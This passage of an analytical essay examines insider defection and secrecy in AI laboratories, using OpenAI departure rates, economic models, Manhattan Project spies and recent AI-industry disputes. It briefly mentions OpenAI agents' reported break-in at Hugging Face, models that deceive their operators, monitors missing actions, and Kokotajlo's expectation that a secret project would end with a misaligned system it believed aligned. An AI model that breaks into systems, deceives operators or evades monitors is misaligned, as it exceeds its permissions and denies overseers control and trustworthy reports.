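Both OpenAI rates are very rough and probably too low for people who know the important secrets. Most of the 7,000 person-years belong to employees who joined recently and have had little time to leave, and many have jobs that would not teach them how to build a model. If only one employee in ten knows enough to found a serious rival, the 0.04% rate becomes 0.4% for those who do, and a project with 50 such people has a 63% chance of producing a rival within five years. But people who leave OpenAI to found a company also have an unusual advantage in raising money, because investors know OpenAI's name. A founder from a project that officially does not exist would find it harder.

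These rates also leave out people who join an existing competitor, which is easier than founding one. Sherwood News traced 702 OpenAI employees who had signed a letter supporting Sam Altman when the board dismissed him in November 2023. Ten months later, 41 of them, about 6%, had left the company. At least two, John Schulman and Steven Bills, had joined Anthropic, a rate of about 0.3% a year. This is a minimum, because Sherwood News relied on public employment records and several prominent researchers had not signed the letter.

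The letter also shows why a fixed p can be misleading. Its signers threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft if the board did not resign, so for a few days nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees were potential defectors. Most stayed once he returned.

### When a rival needs a team

Few researchers can build a competing system alone. Suppose a rival needs five people from the old project, and each member has a 5% chance of being willing to leave. If they still decide independently, the chance that a team contains at least five willing people is about 0.3% for a team of 20, 10% for a team of 50, and 56% for a team of 100. The team of 100 is roughly 200 times as likely as the team of 20 to supply a full founding group, although it is only five times as large.

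The apparent strong advantage of small teams depends on the assumption that people decide independently. Suppose instead that the staff consist of groups of five close colleagues who always act together, and that each group has a 5% chance of being willing. Each individual is as likely to be willing as before, but the risk for the team of 20, which has four such groups, rises from 0.3% to 19%. For the team of 100, which has twenty groups, it rises only from 56% to 64%. Friendships therefore raise the risk far more in a small team, which would otherwise almost never have five willing people at once.

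Researchers tend to leave in groups. When Mira Murati announced her departure from OpenAI in September 2024, Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, who ran a research team, resigned within hours. Zoph joined her in founding Thinking Machines Lab and later returned to OpenAI with two colleagues, as Kahn and Goldman reported. Discovery Loop's four founders also left Google together, and most of David Silver's "cofounders" had worked with him before.

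People who might not leave alone may follow a well-known leader, who can raise money, knows which colleagues are good, and can ask them privately whether they are interested. Researchers also have less reason to stay once close collaborators leave, because much of what they could do together is now possible only at the new company.

One departure can cause others. If each person who leaves persuades, on average, half of another person to follow, each independent departure eventually leads to an average of two departures, including the first. If the average is 0.8, the total is five. An estimate based on quiet years will miss most of this effect, since it begins only after someone leaves.

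Leaders also seem to leave more often than their staff. By September 2024 only three of OpenAI's eleven co-founders remained, including Greg Brockman, who was on leave. This isn't directly comparable with the 6% of signatories who left, because the co-founders had almost nine years to leave and the signatories had only ten months. But assuming a constant rate over those years, about 14% of the remaining co-founders left each year, roughly twice the rate for the signatories. Few of them founded rivals, but each was someone others might follow.

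### Why knowledge-based firms stay flat

*The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy*, by the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales (2000), studies how a founder can hire people without creating competitors. It begins with a watchmaker who has a better way of making watches and wants to hire two workers, Ram and Pietro. The town has room for only one watchmaker, the one who can produce the most. Anyone who works directly with her can copy her method, but imperfectly, producing 0.75 units instead of 1.

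If both workers report to the watchmaker, neither can beat her. They have never learned to work with each other, so a worker who leaves goes alone and produces 0.75, while she produces 1. But if Ram reports to Pietro, Ram has learned to work only with Pietro and will follow him out. Together they produce 1.5 and drive her out of business. Pietro pays Ram half of what Ram produces and keeps 1.125, compared with 0.75 if he had stayed. He needs both the method and a subordinate to make leaving worthwhile.

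Rajan and Zingales had the founding of Intel in mind. Robert Noyce was the general manager of Fairchild Semiconductor, and Gordon Moore was its head of research. Shortly before they left to found Intel, a scientist in Moore's department discovered a new way of making memory chips. Noyce and Moore took Fairchild employees and a lot of knowledge with them, and the technique became an important part of Intel's planned product line.

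The watchmaker can reduce the danger by hiring Pietro first and Ram later, provided that Pietro's copy of the method would be less than half as good as the original. Pietro can't beat her on his own. After he has spent a year learning to work with her, he has more to lose by leaving, so she can safely give him a subordinate. Senior employees then form a loyal core that lets the firm take on more newcomers.

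A firm grows much more slowly if its main asset is an idea or a piece of code that everyone has to know. In the model, the founder of such a firm can at first hire only one manager, because two would produce more than she could. The firm may even stop growing at four. Rajan and Zingales therefore expect businesses that depend on knowledge, such as law firms and consultancies, to stay flat and to promise their best people a share of ownership. Companies that depend on physical capital, such as car makers, can grow large and have many layers of management, because employees who leave can't take the factory with them.

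A large AI laboratory has features of both a law firm and a car maker. Employees can leave with knowledge of its methods, but using them takes an enormous amount of computing hardware, which stays behind. OpenAI grew from 375 people to about 4,500 in less than four years, which is more like a car maker's growth than a law firm's. An engineer unknown to investors would learn a great deal there and still have no way to train a leading model.

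But a new company with enough money can rent the same kind of hardware, and investors readily fund famous researchers. Kahn reports that Silver's company was worth $5 billion by September 2026. For people like Silver, a laboratory is closer to a law firm, where a partner can leave and take the clients. We should expect a compute-heavy laboratory to keep most of its staff but remain vulnerable to defection by its best-known leaders and the teams they have built. A government project with a legal monopoly on large training runs would be much less vulnerable, because even a famous researcher who left could not rent enough hardware.

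The watchmaker's town also has room for only one producer, whereas several AI companies can survive side by side, so someone who leaves an AI project doesn't have to outproduce the old employer. A flat organisation, in which no manager has a loyal team, therefore protects an AI project less than it protects the watchmaker. It may also give researchers little reason to learn skills that are useful only inside the project.

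### The unilateralist's curse

A larger group is riskier because it contains more people who might leave, and because it is more likely to contain someone who is badly wrong about whether leaving would do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which every member wants what is best for the world and any member can act without the others' consent. Each member estimates how much good the action would do and acts if the estimate is positive. Even if most members recognize that the action is harmful, one member who wrongly expects it to do good will take it.

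Suppose a new rival would do harm, with a true value of −1, and each insider's estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each insider then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the rival would do good. The chance that at least one of N insiders makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as before, where p is now the chance of a mistake. That comes to about 50% for four insiders and 97% for twenty. On average, the most optimistic of the twenty will put the value at about +0.9.

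Nobody in this example is selfish, and the group as a whole is not biased. The average estimate would be close to the truth, especially in a large group, but whether anyone leaves depends on the highest estimate. A project that hires only well-meaning people will therefore still have this problem, which gets worse as it hires more of them.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He first resolved to tell no one, but after war broke out he decided it was better to share the idea and told his colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Other physicists probably had the same idea and may also have kept quiet, but that could not prevent Rotblat from sharing it. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the danger of a German bomb.

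Insiders can correct for this tendency without talking to each other if each asks, before acting, what it would mean to be the only person in the group who thinks the action is a good idea. In one version of the model, when two people both reason this way, each should act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. A researcher who wants to found a safer laboratory could similarly ask why equally informed colleagues with the same concern have stayed. They may lack money or courage, but they may also be right to stay.

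Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that group members share their evidence and discuss it. This is hard for someone planning to defect, because raising the subject may get them dismissed or cut off from information. In a secretive project, the insider also can't ask outsiders for a second opinion without revealing the secret.

The model fits insider defection imperfectly because it assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. Founders of AI companies usually believe that a rival would be good because they would be the ones running it. The model also assumes that people make errors independently, but colleagues who read the same documents and eat lunch together probably make many of the same errors. If all twenty insiders made the same error, the chance that any of them acted wrongly would be 16%, the same as for one person.

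A founder's need for partners is another safeguard. If a harmful rival needs five founders, and each of twenty insiders independently has a 16% chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least five do is about 20%, compared with 97% for at least one. The safeguard is much weaker in a group of 100, where on average sixteen people would make the mistake. It is also weaker when founders recruit their friends, who tend to agree with them.

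*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act without permission have generally done more good than harm, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice. If the existing project is dangerous and most of its staff are too loyal to see it, we would want the one dissenter to act. The mathematics applies only when the rival would in fact do harm, and an insider can't use it to find out whether the rival would.

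### Is a small team safer?

The calculations so far mostly favour keeping the group small. People in the early forum debates about building Friendly AI in private often took this for granted, but in 2011 one participant argued that a larger group also had security advantages. On this view, five people, probably friends, might do anything with a superhuman AI, whatever they had said beforehand, while a hundred strangers working for fame and money would compete with and supervise each other and be much harder for anyone to control. A reply compared the preference for small teams with "security through obscurity", relying on attackers not knowing how a system works, which computer security experts tend to ridicule. It added that the NSA gets away with some of this despite being large.

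Supervision by colleagues protects the weights and the code, and it may stop a small clique from taking over the project. It does little to prevent an ordinary departure, because a researcher who resigns and takes nothing gives colleagues very little to notice. Suppose each close colleague has a 10% chance of noticing that someone is copying files. Four colleagues would catch the thief 34% of the time, and nineteen would do so 86% of the time. But people in a large organisation work closely with only a few others, so the number of useful observers grows much more slowly than the staff.

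In another exchange, in 2013, participants discussed a very discreet team that a single wealthy donor could fund. One participant thought this was probably the best way to avoid theft, but doubted that such a team could attract enough talented people or that one donor could fund a large enough group. The participant also warned that a small team might be more likely to build an unfriendly AI by accident, because fewer people would be looking for errors.

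Each departure also does more damage in a small team. When Daniel Gross went to Meta, Safe Superintelligence lost one of its three founders. OpenAI has lost far more people and still has thousands. In a team of five, each person probably knows most of the design, and the remaining four may struggle to continue without the one who left. The old project's lead then shrinks, both because it slows down and because the rival speeds up.

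Whether a larger team puts more of a project's lead at risk depends on how the knowledge is distributed. Suppose all of a project's know-how would save a competitor twelve months, and each insider has a 1% chance of defecting per year. If everyone knows everything, a team of ten averages 0.1 defections a year, for an expected loss of 1.2 months, and a team of a hundred averages one, for an expected loss of twelve months. This counts the full twelve months for each defection, though a second defector to the same rival would add little. If the know-how is instead divided equally, a defector from the team of ten takes 1.2 months' worth and one from the team of a hundred takes 0.12. The expected loss is then 0.12 months a year for both teams.

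In real projects, a few senior researchers usually understand most of the system, while many others know only their own part. Hiring another hundred engineers may therefore add less risk than telling another senior person the whole plan.

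## Does secrecy lower the risk or raise it?

When a project withholds secrets from its own staff as well as from outsiders, fewer people can take anything important to a competitor. But secrecy also makes those secrets more valuable to the insiders who do know them, and it may give them more reason to leave.

The expected loss of lead is again the number of people who know, times each person's yearly chance p of defecting, times the months of lead lost per defection. A fairly open project might share its plans with 50 people, each with a 1% chance of defecting. Competitors already know much of what these people know, so a defection shortens its lead by only six months, and the expected loss is three months a year. A more secretive project might tell only ten people, but a defection shortens its lead by twelve months. If p is still 1%, its expected loss is 1.2 months a year. It does worse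 than the open project only if secrecy raises p above 2.5%.

Secrecy raises p by an amount that depends on what the project hides. It can hide its methods (how it builds and trains the system), its results (what the system can do) or its existence. Most AI companies publicise their results and hide many of their methods. The Manhattan Project hid all three from the public until the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

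### What outsiders will pay for a secret

A competitor will pay extra for a researcher only if it thinks the researcher knows something it doesn't. Suppose one of a project's 50 researchers knows a method that would save a competitor $40 million, and outsiders can't tell which one. The method adds only $0.8 million to what the competitor should offer a researcher picked at random. If the project announces the result and names the inventor, the competitor could offer the inventor up to $40 million extra.

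The inventor can approach the competitor, but has to prove that the method works. A competitor that has heard enough to be convinced may no longer need to hire the inventor. The problem is worst when neither the inventor nor the project is known. Anton and Yao described the same problem for employees who reveal an idea to their own managers.

Secrecy does not stop rivals from recruiting people who are already well known. Safe Superintelligence had released nothing when Meta hired its co-founder Daniel Gross in 2025. Meta had first tried to buy the company, but Ilya Sutskever refused. Gross was already a well-known investor, so Meta did not need to see the company's research to know that it wanted him. Nobody has shown that he took technical secrets with him.

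A ban on publishing may also make researchers leave sooner. Scientists build their reputations through published work, so those who can't publish become less known each year and get worse outside offers. This helps the project keep them later on, but an ambitious researcher may foresee this and leave while people still remember their earlier papers. Miles Brundage left OpenAI partly because he wanted to publish freely.

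### Dividing the secrets

Compartmentalisation lets a project employ many people without telling each of them everything. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) models a similar problem in criminal gangs. In the model, a member who tells a colleague something incriminating becomes more reliable, because the colleague can now punish them for not cooperating. But if the police catch the colleague, they catch the member too.

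In a simple example, a gang of four gains 1 for each member who confides in somebody and loses 2 for each member caught. Confiding in a second person adds nothing. The police have a 25% chance of catching each member directly. Confiding in one colleague leads to an extra capture only if the police catch the colleague and would otherwise have missed the member. The chance of this is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, so the expected loss is 0.375. This is less than the gain of 1, so members should confide.

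If the gang's four members split into pairs and confide only in their partners, the gang gains 4 × (1 − 0.375) = 2.5. If all four told each other everything, one capture would expose them all, so each member's risk of capture would rise from 25% to 68% and the gang's gain would fall to about 0.5. Separate pairs are therefore better when everyone runs a similar risk. If the police can catch some members much more easily than others, those members should confide in the people who are hardest to catch, which creates a hierarchy with a well-informed centre. In the example, two members with a 25% risk become the centre once the risk for the other two exceeds about 44%.

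Baccara and Bar-Isaac suggest that firms may face the same trade-off when they fear that competitors will poach well-informed staff. In an AI project, a defection corresponds to the arrest and exposes parts of the design. In the table, four researchers each develop a quarter of the design, and each has a 10% chance of defecting before they finish. In the last two columns, one of them, the leader, has a 30% chance instead. Any defectors join the same rival.

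| Who knows what | Average share lost | Chance of losing everything | Average share lost, restless leader | Chance of losing everything, restless leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows only their own quarter | 10% | 0.01% | 15% | 0.03% |
| Two pairs share within the pair | 19% | 4% | 28% | 7% |
| The leader knows everything, the others only their own quarter | 17% | 10% | 35% | 30% |
| Everyone knows everything | 34% | 34% | 49% | 49% |

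If the leader is as loyal as everyone else, the hierarchy loses slightly less on average than the pairs do. If the leader is more likely to leave than the others, it loses more on average and is much more likely to lose the whole design. Baccara and Bar-Isaac would put the safest person at the centre, but in an AI laboratory the best-informed person is usually whoever leads the work, and OpenAI's co-founders seem to have left more often than its staff. *A Theory of Trade Secrets in Firms* (Zabojnik, 2002) assumes that each manager knows the secrets of their own level and every level below. Where that is true, compartments protect a project mainly against junior people leaving.

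In another version of the gang model, the police watch for crimes rather than particular people. The best-informed member should then commit no crimes, to avoid notice. An AI project does something similar if it keeps its chief designer's name off papers and keeps the designer away from conferences where competitors recruit.

Compartments also slow the work, because people repeat mistakes their colleagues have already made. Suppose the whole design is worth 12 months of lead and takes 24 months to finish. If the leader is as loyal as everyone else, moving from full sharing to pairs cuts the expected loss of lead from 4.1 months to 2.3. But if the change also slows the project by more than about 8%, it loses more time than it saves. As with split audits, people may also miss faults in how the parts interact.

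### What secrecy rules do to loyalty

Secrecy rules may also change how people feel about keeping a secret. In *Should I Keep a Secret?*, David Hannah (2005) interviewed 111 employees of two high-tech companies. Their familiarity with their company's secrecy rules, and how far they thought the company enforced them, affected how obliged they felt to protect its secrets. But Hannah measured how employees felt, and they may act differently when a competitor makes them an offer.

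Many employees barely know their employer's secrecy rules. In research Hannah described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Keeping Trade Secrets Secret*, many remembered signing an agreement when they joined but not what it said. strategy+business' *Listen Do You Want to Know a Secret* reports that staff tend to see such rules as confusing, invasive or heavy-handed. It recommends that managers present secrecy as central to the company's strategy, as they would safety or ethics. This should be easier in an AI project whose staff believe secrecy protects the world, but if they stop believing that, they have a reason to leave.

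Loyalties can also change after someone moves. Hannah (2007), in *An Examination of the Factors that Influence Whether Newcomers Protect or Share*, found that people who felt more loyal to a new employer were more likely to share the old one's secrets. Those with balanced loyalties might share information in ways they could see as fair to both. For example, an AI researcher might refuse to describe an old employer's training method but warn new colleagues against an approach that failed there. A defector who founds a company can hardly have balanced loyalties, because the new employer is their own.

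Feldman (2006), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Trade Secrets*, surveyed 260 high-tech employees in Silicon Valley about information that a departing employee might share. Whether the employee had downloaded the information affected respondents' own intention to share it and their sense of what others thought. People probably feel freer to use what they remember, which includes much of an AI researcher's most useful knowledge. The sample was not random, so the answers may not represent Silicon Valley as a whole.

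### Fuchs, Hall and Rotblat

The Manhattan Project tried to keep secrets among tens of thousands of people. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws on the historian Alex Wellerstein, who distinguishes three aims of the project's security: stopping enemy spies, stopping spies from allies such as the Soviet Union, and keeping politicians and the public from discovering the project while preventing its scientists from seeing the whole of it. The project largely achieved all of these except stopping allied spies.

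General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, feared that Congress would cut off its funding if it learned the cost. He later testified that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions, not on finding disloyal people. The FBI and army intelligence, which disliked each other, shared the job of catching spies. Fewer than 0.1% of the project's employees spied for the Soviet Union, but a disproportionate number of them were high-ranking. Restricting employees to the information they needed could not stop spies whose work required them to know a lot.

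Klaus Fuchs fled Germany because the Gestapo was after him as a communist activist. He began passing secrets to Soviet intelligence while working on nuclear weapons in England and continued after he moved to the American project. He took some money from the Soviets but said he did so to prove his loyalty. In his confession, he described dividing his mind so that one part could be friends with his colleagues while the other spied on them.

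Theodore Hall, also a communist, was the project's youngest physicist. In 1944, at 19, he approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered to spy. He said the Soviet Union was the only country "that could be trusted with such a terrible thing", and that it should follow the bomb's progress so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. In the 1990s he suggested that he might have helped prevent a nuclear war. Like some founders of AI companies, Hall feared what would happen if only one side had a powerful technology.

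Joseph Rotblat had similar doubts about American intentions but did not help a competitor. He had joined to make sure that Germany would not be the only country with a bomb, and was disturbed to hear Groves say that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up its own bomb programme, he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of spying and let him go on condition that he did not tell his colleagues the real reason, so those who might have shared his doubts never heard his argument. He returned to Britain and later worked in medical physics.

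Fuchs, Hall and Rotblat worked under much the same secrecy, so secrecy cannot explain why only Fuchs and Hall helped another government. They differed mainly in whom they trusted. Fuchs and Hall believed that the Soviet Union would use the bomb well or at least keep the United States in check, while Rotblat did not want to help anyone build it once the German threat had gone. But secrecy limited what all three could do about their doubts, because they could not argue in public about whether the project should continue or whether the Soviets should know of it.

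### How much time did the spies save?

Soviet spies sent about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. These described methods for separating uranium and the design of the implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until it sets off a chain reaction. The plutonium design was especially useful because Western governments had bought up most of the high-quality uranium ore. The Soviets could make plutonium from their poorer ore, but a uranium bomb would have taken them longer.

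The Soviet atomic programme received the design of the American plutonium bomb from two separate spies. The second copy helped convince the programme's heads that the first was not an American trick. This mattered to them because they had reason to expect execution if their first test failed. They tested a copy of the bomb in August 1949.

The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, which would mean espionage saved them two or three years. Michael Gordin, another historian, thinks it may have saved no time, because the Soviets checked and adapted everything so laboriously, though he concedes that they "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* leans towards Holloway's view because checking a design should be easier than inventing one, but it treats his estimate as a subjective guess. It adds that even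 a gain in certainty could matter. Stalin supported North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans from intervening.

A defector probably saves a competitor more time than a spy who passes the same facts. Defectors who found the competitor are their own source, so they don't have to check whether the source is lying, and they can explain what a document leaves out. Some Soviet spies moved to the Soviet Union, but distrust limited how much the Soviets could use them.

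The Americans also gave away useful information on purpose. Less than a week after Hiroshima, they published the Smyth Report, an official history of the project with strategic omissions. Groves hoped one authorised account would stop journalists and former employees from revealing more. He thought the important secrets were the most advanced technical details. His critics thought an outline of what had worked would save a competitor more time, and Gordin believes they were more right than wrong. The Soviets used the report as a guide to separating uranium and as a textbook for thousands of engineers. If AI is similar, a project could give away more by revealing which approach worked than by leaking a technical detail.

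### A. Q. Khan's rival programme

Abdul Qadeer Khan's case is much closer to insider defection than Fuchs's or Hall's, because he left to build a competing programme. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 for a Dutch contractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges. He had limited clearance, but his employer needed someone to translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge, and translating them let him see technology that his clearance should have kept from him.

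After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Khan offered his help to Pakistan's government. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* attributes his offer to nationalism. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that supplied the parts, and soon ran his own enrichment programme. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

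Urenco's existence was public, and hiding it would hardly have stopped Khan, who worked for its contractor. Stricter limits on what each worker could see might have stopped him, but such limits create a constant temptation to make exceptions, because the person available to do a job may not be allowed to see it. Khan also found the names of suppliers valuable, though they were not part of the centrifuge design. An AI project may similarly guard its training methods but overlook how useful its list of data and chip suppliers would be to someone founding a rival.

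Excessive suspicion can also help a rival. During the Cold War, the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations that he was a spy. He later built missiles for China. The deportation gave China the knowledge that American officials had feared it was getting, though Qian did not choose to defect and nobody can know whether he would otherwise have stayed.

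### Using distrust against unsafe projects

In 2013, *Snowdenizing UFAI* proposed a whistleblower pledge that was meant to slow unsafe AI projects by making them fear leaks, even if no leak occurred. Intelligence agencies had slowed themselves in this way after Edward Snowden's revelations, when they began requiring two people to work together to open sensitive files and probably turned away some good applicants.

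A commenter objected that some researchers would refuse the pledge and that governments would prefer to hire those researchers. Suppose 40 of 100 qualified researchers care about safety, and half of those 40 sign. A project that hires only people who have not signed chooses from 80, of whom 20 care about safety, so the share who care falls from 40% to 25%. The post's answer was that only a few people might be capable of building AGI, and if they shared the same principles, a project could not manage without them. The commenter agreed that nearly universal support might work but saw no way to get it.

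Other commenters questioned whether managers had much to fear. One estimated that about five million Americans held high security clearances, yet there had been perhaps 10 or 20 leaks for ethical reasons in two decades. Most of those people probably never saw anything worth leaking, so the low rate overstates how loyal the people who did were. Another commenter thought that exposing a government's AI project might only make the government speed it up and hide it better.

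If the pledge did drive conscientious people out of secret projects, fewer insiders would defect over safety. But competitors might find it easier to win over the remaining staff with money, and nobody inside would argue for caution. One commenter suggested promising money to anyone who suffered a great personal loss by exposing the risks. That would at least let worried insiders speak out without founding a company to support themselves.

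### Should anyone train AGI in secret?

Daniel Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI would start a race that someone careless would win. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) he explains why he changed his mind. He guessed that AI companies typically announced new capabilities three to nine months after developing them. He expected them to hide AGI for longer while they used it to automate their own research.

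If the project were secret, only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely end up with a misaligned system that they believed was aligned. Even if the system did what they wanted, it would give them unprecedented power. He expects they would tell the president early, so that the White House would treat a later whistleblower as a traitor.

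Kokotajlo wants companies to keep model weights secret but publish what their newest systems can do and why they consider them safe. He would let at least ten thousand outside researchers test the models that companies use internally, and let employees criticise the safety case in public without prior approval. He accepts that this would let some bad actors learn things sooner.

One security argument for secrecy is that it protects the lead that Soares and Yudkowsky want for safety work. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which the danger is greatest when competitors are hostile, know about each other's projects and are closely matched in progress. Leaks and defections can worsen all three conditions.

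Kokotajlo replies that competitors will race about as hard as they can whether or not a company announces its progress. He also expects the Chinese government to discover a secret American project, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. A commenter on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that if everyone's progress is secret, a project can't know it is ahead. It might have to assume a competitor is just as close, and so spend as little time on safety as possible.

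Much of this disagreement is about whom secrecy keeps out. If it stops the public and outside scientists but not foreign spies, it weakens oversight and does little to protect the lead. The security argument is stronger for ideas that competitors have not stolen and would not soon discover. Kokotajlo's compromise partly addresses that concern, because outside testers can learn what a system does without learning how to build one. The compromise would also help reduce defection, because staff who can publish their doubts have less reason to leave over them and can hear from outside experts who disagree.

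### OpenAI's three dismissals

A company can also drive out people it suspects of sharing too much. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) summarises the Journal's report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

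OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct and several policy violations but gave no specific reasons. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to its agents' break-in at the company Hugging Face, which METR had investigated. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

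Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups. They wrote that the company was still developing its rules for working with outsiders during the investigation. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and he says OpenAI told him orally it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. Balesni had been discussing with people at other companies how to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. The letter says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

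Wang recounted that OpenAI told her the reason was her access to an executive's email. The letter says she was given this access for recruiting and had asked to have it removed, but the IT department failed to act. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute. The researchers have reason to defend their conduct, but they gave specific details that OpenAI could respond to. OpenAI has made only general accusations, perhaps because the details are confidential. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company repeatedly denied punishing the researchers for being outspoken or working with outside researchers.

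This is not insider defection, since nothing public suggests that the three researchers shared information to build a rival. But the dispute matters for a secretive project whichever side is right. If the researchers are right, staff may stop raising concerns because they don't know which conversations could get them fired, and some may decide that leaving is safer. If OpenAI is right, ignoring the violations could have taught other staff that its rules did not matter. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, which would help in both cases. Dismissed researchers also keep their knowledge and have much less reason to be loyal.

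### Restricting the cryptography findings

Late in 2026 the AI companies had a stronger reason to keep information within a small group. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they found the weaknesses. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new encryption standards that should replace the old ones.

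*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to halt their cryptography research. Any further work was to stay with a small team that coordinated with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private discussions began in the summer and stayed secret for months, and that it was unclear whether every company had paused. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency was disputing accounts of the request.

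A small team reduces the number of people who could leak the methods, but it makes each member more valuable to AI companies, criminals and foreign governments. OpenAI and Anthropic made their discoveries separately, so they have less to gain by hiring from each other, especially if they found the same weaknesses. A laboratory that had found nothing would gain much more. It could learn from the joint statement that there is something to find, but not how to find it.

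This secret should also become less valuable with time. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, and the government wants others to hurry too. Team members can therefore see why they are keeping quiet and roughly when it will matter less. A researcher who must hide an AI training method until competitors catch up has no such timetable.

### Which secrets are worth keeping?

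Keeping methods secret probably lowers the risk on balance when a project has a long lead. Methods take time to explain, and a project can divide them so that few people know enough to rebuild the system. Secrecy makes those few people more valuable, but publishing everything would give up the lead. If competitors are only a few months behind, there is less to protect, and dividing the knowledge may lose the project more time than it saves.

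Results are harder to divide, because one sentence is often enough to state them. Announcing a result gives researchers public credit and removes a secret that a defector could sell, but also shows competitors whom to recruit and which approaches deserve more money. For an ordinary AI capability, announcing it could raise or lower the risk of defection. But disclosing a result that helps people attack the internet could do harm even if nobody founded a rival.

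A project that hides its existence is best protected from outside offers, and its former staff would struggle to prove their experience to investors. But its staff have no public credit, no outside experts to consult and no share price to rely on. We should therefore expect fewer people to leave for money and more to leave because they distrust the project. Hiding the project does not stop insiders who already know whom they want to help, as Fuchs and Hall did.

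Hiding safety problems is the kind of secrecy most likely to backfire. A warning that a model deceives its operators, or that a monitor misses some of its actions, would seldom help a competitor train a better model. Keeping it from outsiders therefore does little to protect the project's lead, and it gives the people most worried about safety a strong reason to leave. Some details, such as exactly how to evade a monitor, should stay private until engineers have fixed the flaw.

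## How far can a defector get, and is a new rival always a harm?

Someone who remembers every important detail of an AI system still needs computing power, money, skilled colleagues and time to rebuild it. Anthropic and xAI each released a model close to the best of its day within about two years. The four younger laboratories in the table had not done so by the dates shown.

| Laboratory | Founded | First large funding round | Early staff | Months to a model near the frontier |
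|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | $124 million, May 2021 | 15–20 at the start | About 26 (Claude, March 2023) |
| xAI | March 2023 | $6 billion, May 2024 | 12 at launch | About 17 (Grok-2, August 2024) |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | $1 billion, late 2024 | About 10 in September 2024 | None by January 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | $2 billion, July 2025 | About 30 at launch | None by January 2026 |
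| Ineffable Intelligence | November 2025 | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | 7 co-founders in September 2026 | None reported by September 2026 |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | 43 in December 2026 | None by December 2026 |

Which models count as near the frontier is partly a matter of judgement. Release dates overstate how long Anthropic took, because it had trained a version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release it then. xAI could move quickly because Elon Musk could pay for hardware before outside investors did. The younger laboratories have not clearly failed, since by January 2026 Thinking Machines was only 11 months old and Safe Superintelligence had said it might release nothing for years.

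A new laboratory has no customers to serve, so it can use most of its chips for research, while the established companies complain that they don't have enough for research, training and customers. But Kahn and Goldman point out that the established companies buy so many chips that Nvidia gives them priority, and that Google makes its own.

Keeping staff is also difficult. New laboratories can offer shares that may be worth billions, but few can match the cash that Meta or OpenAI pays, and shares in a company with no product are risky. Investors dislike it when founders leave, so an old employer can hurt a rival's fundraising by rehiring its own former staff. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI had this in mind when it rehired three members of Thinking Machines' founding team.

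Discovery Loop shows how fast a famous group can get started. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) reports that the company held more than 400 interviews before it had an office, and built its own file system and experiment scheduler within days of launching. He also says its staff are at least ten times as productive as people he has seen elsewhere. He doesn't say how he measured this, and a funding announcement is not a neutral source.

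### How much is a remembered secret worth?

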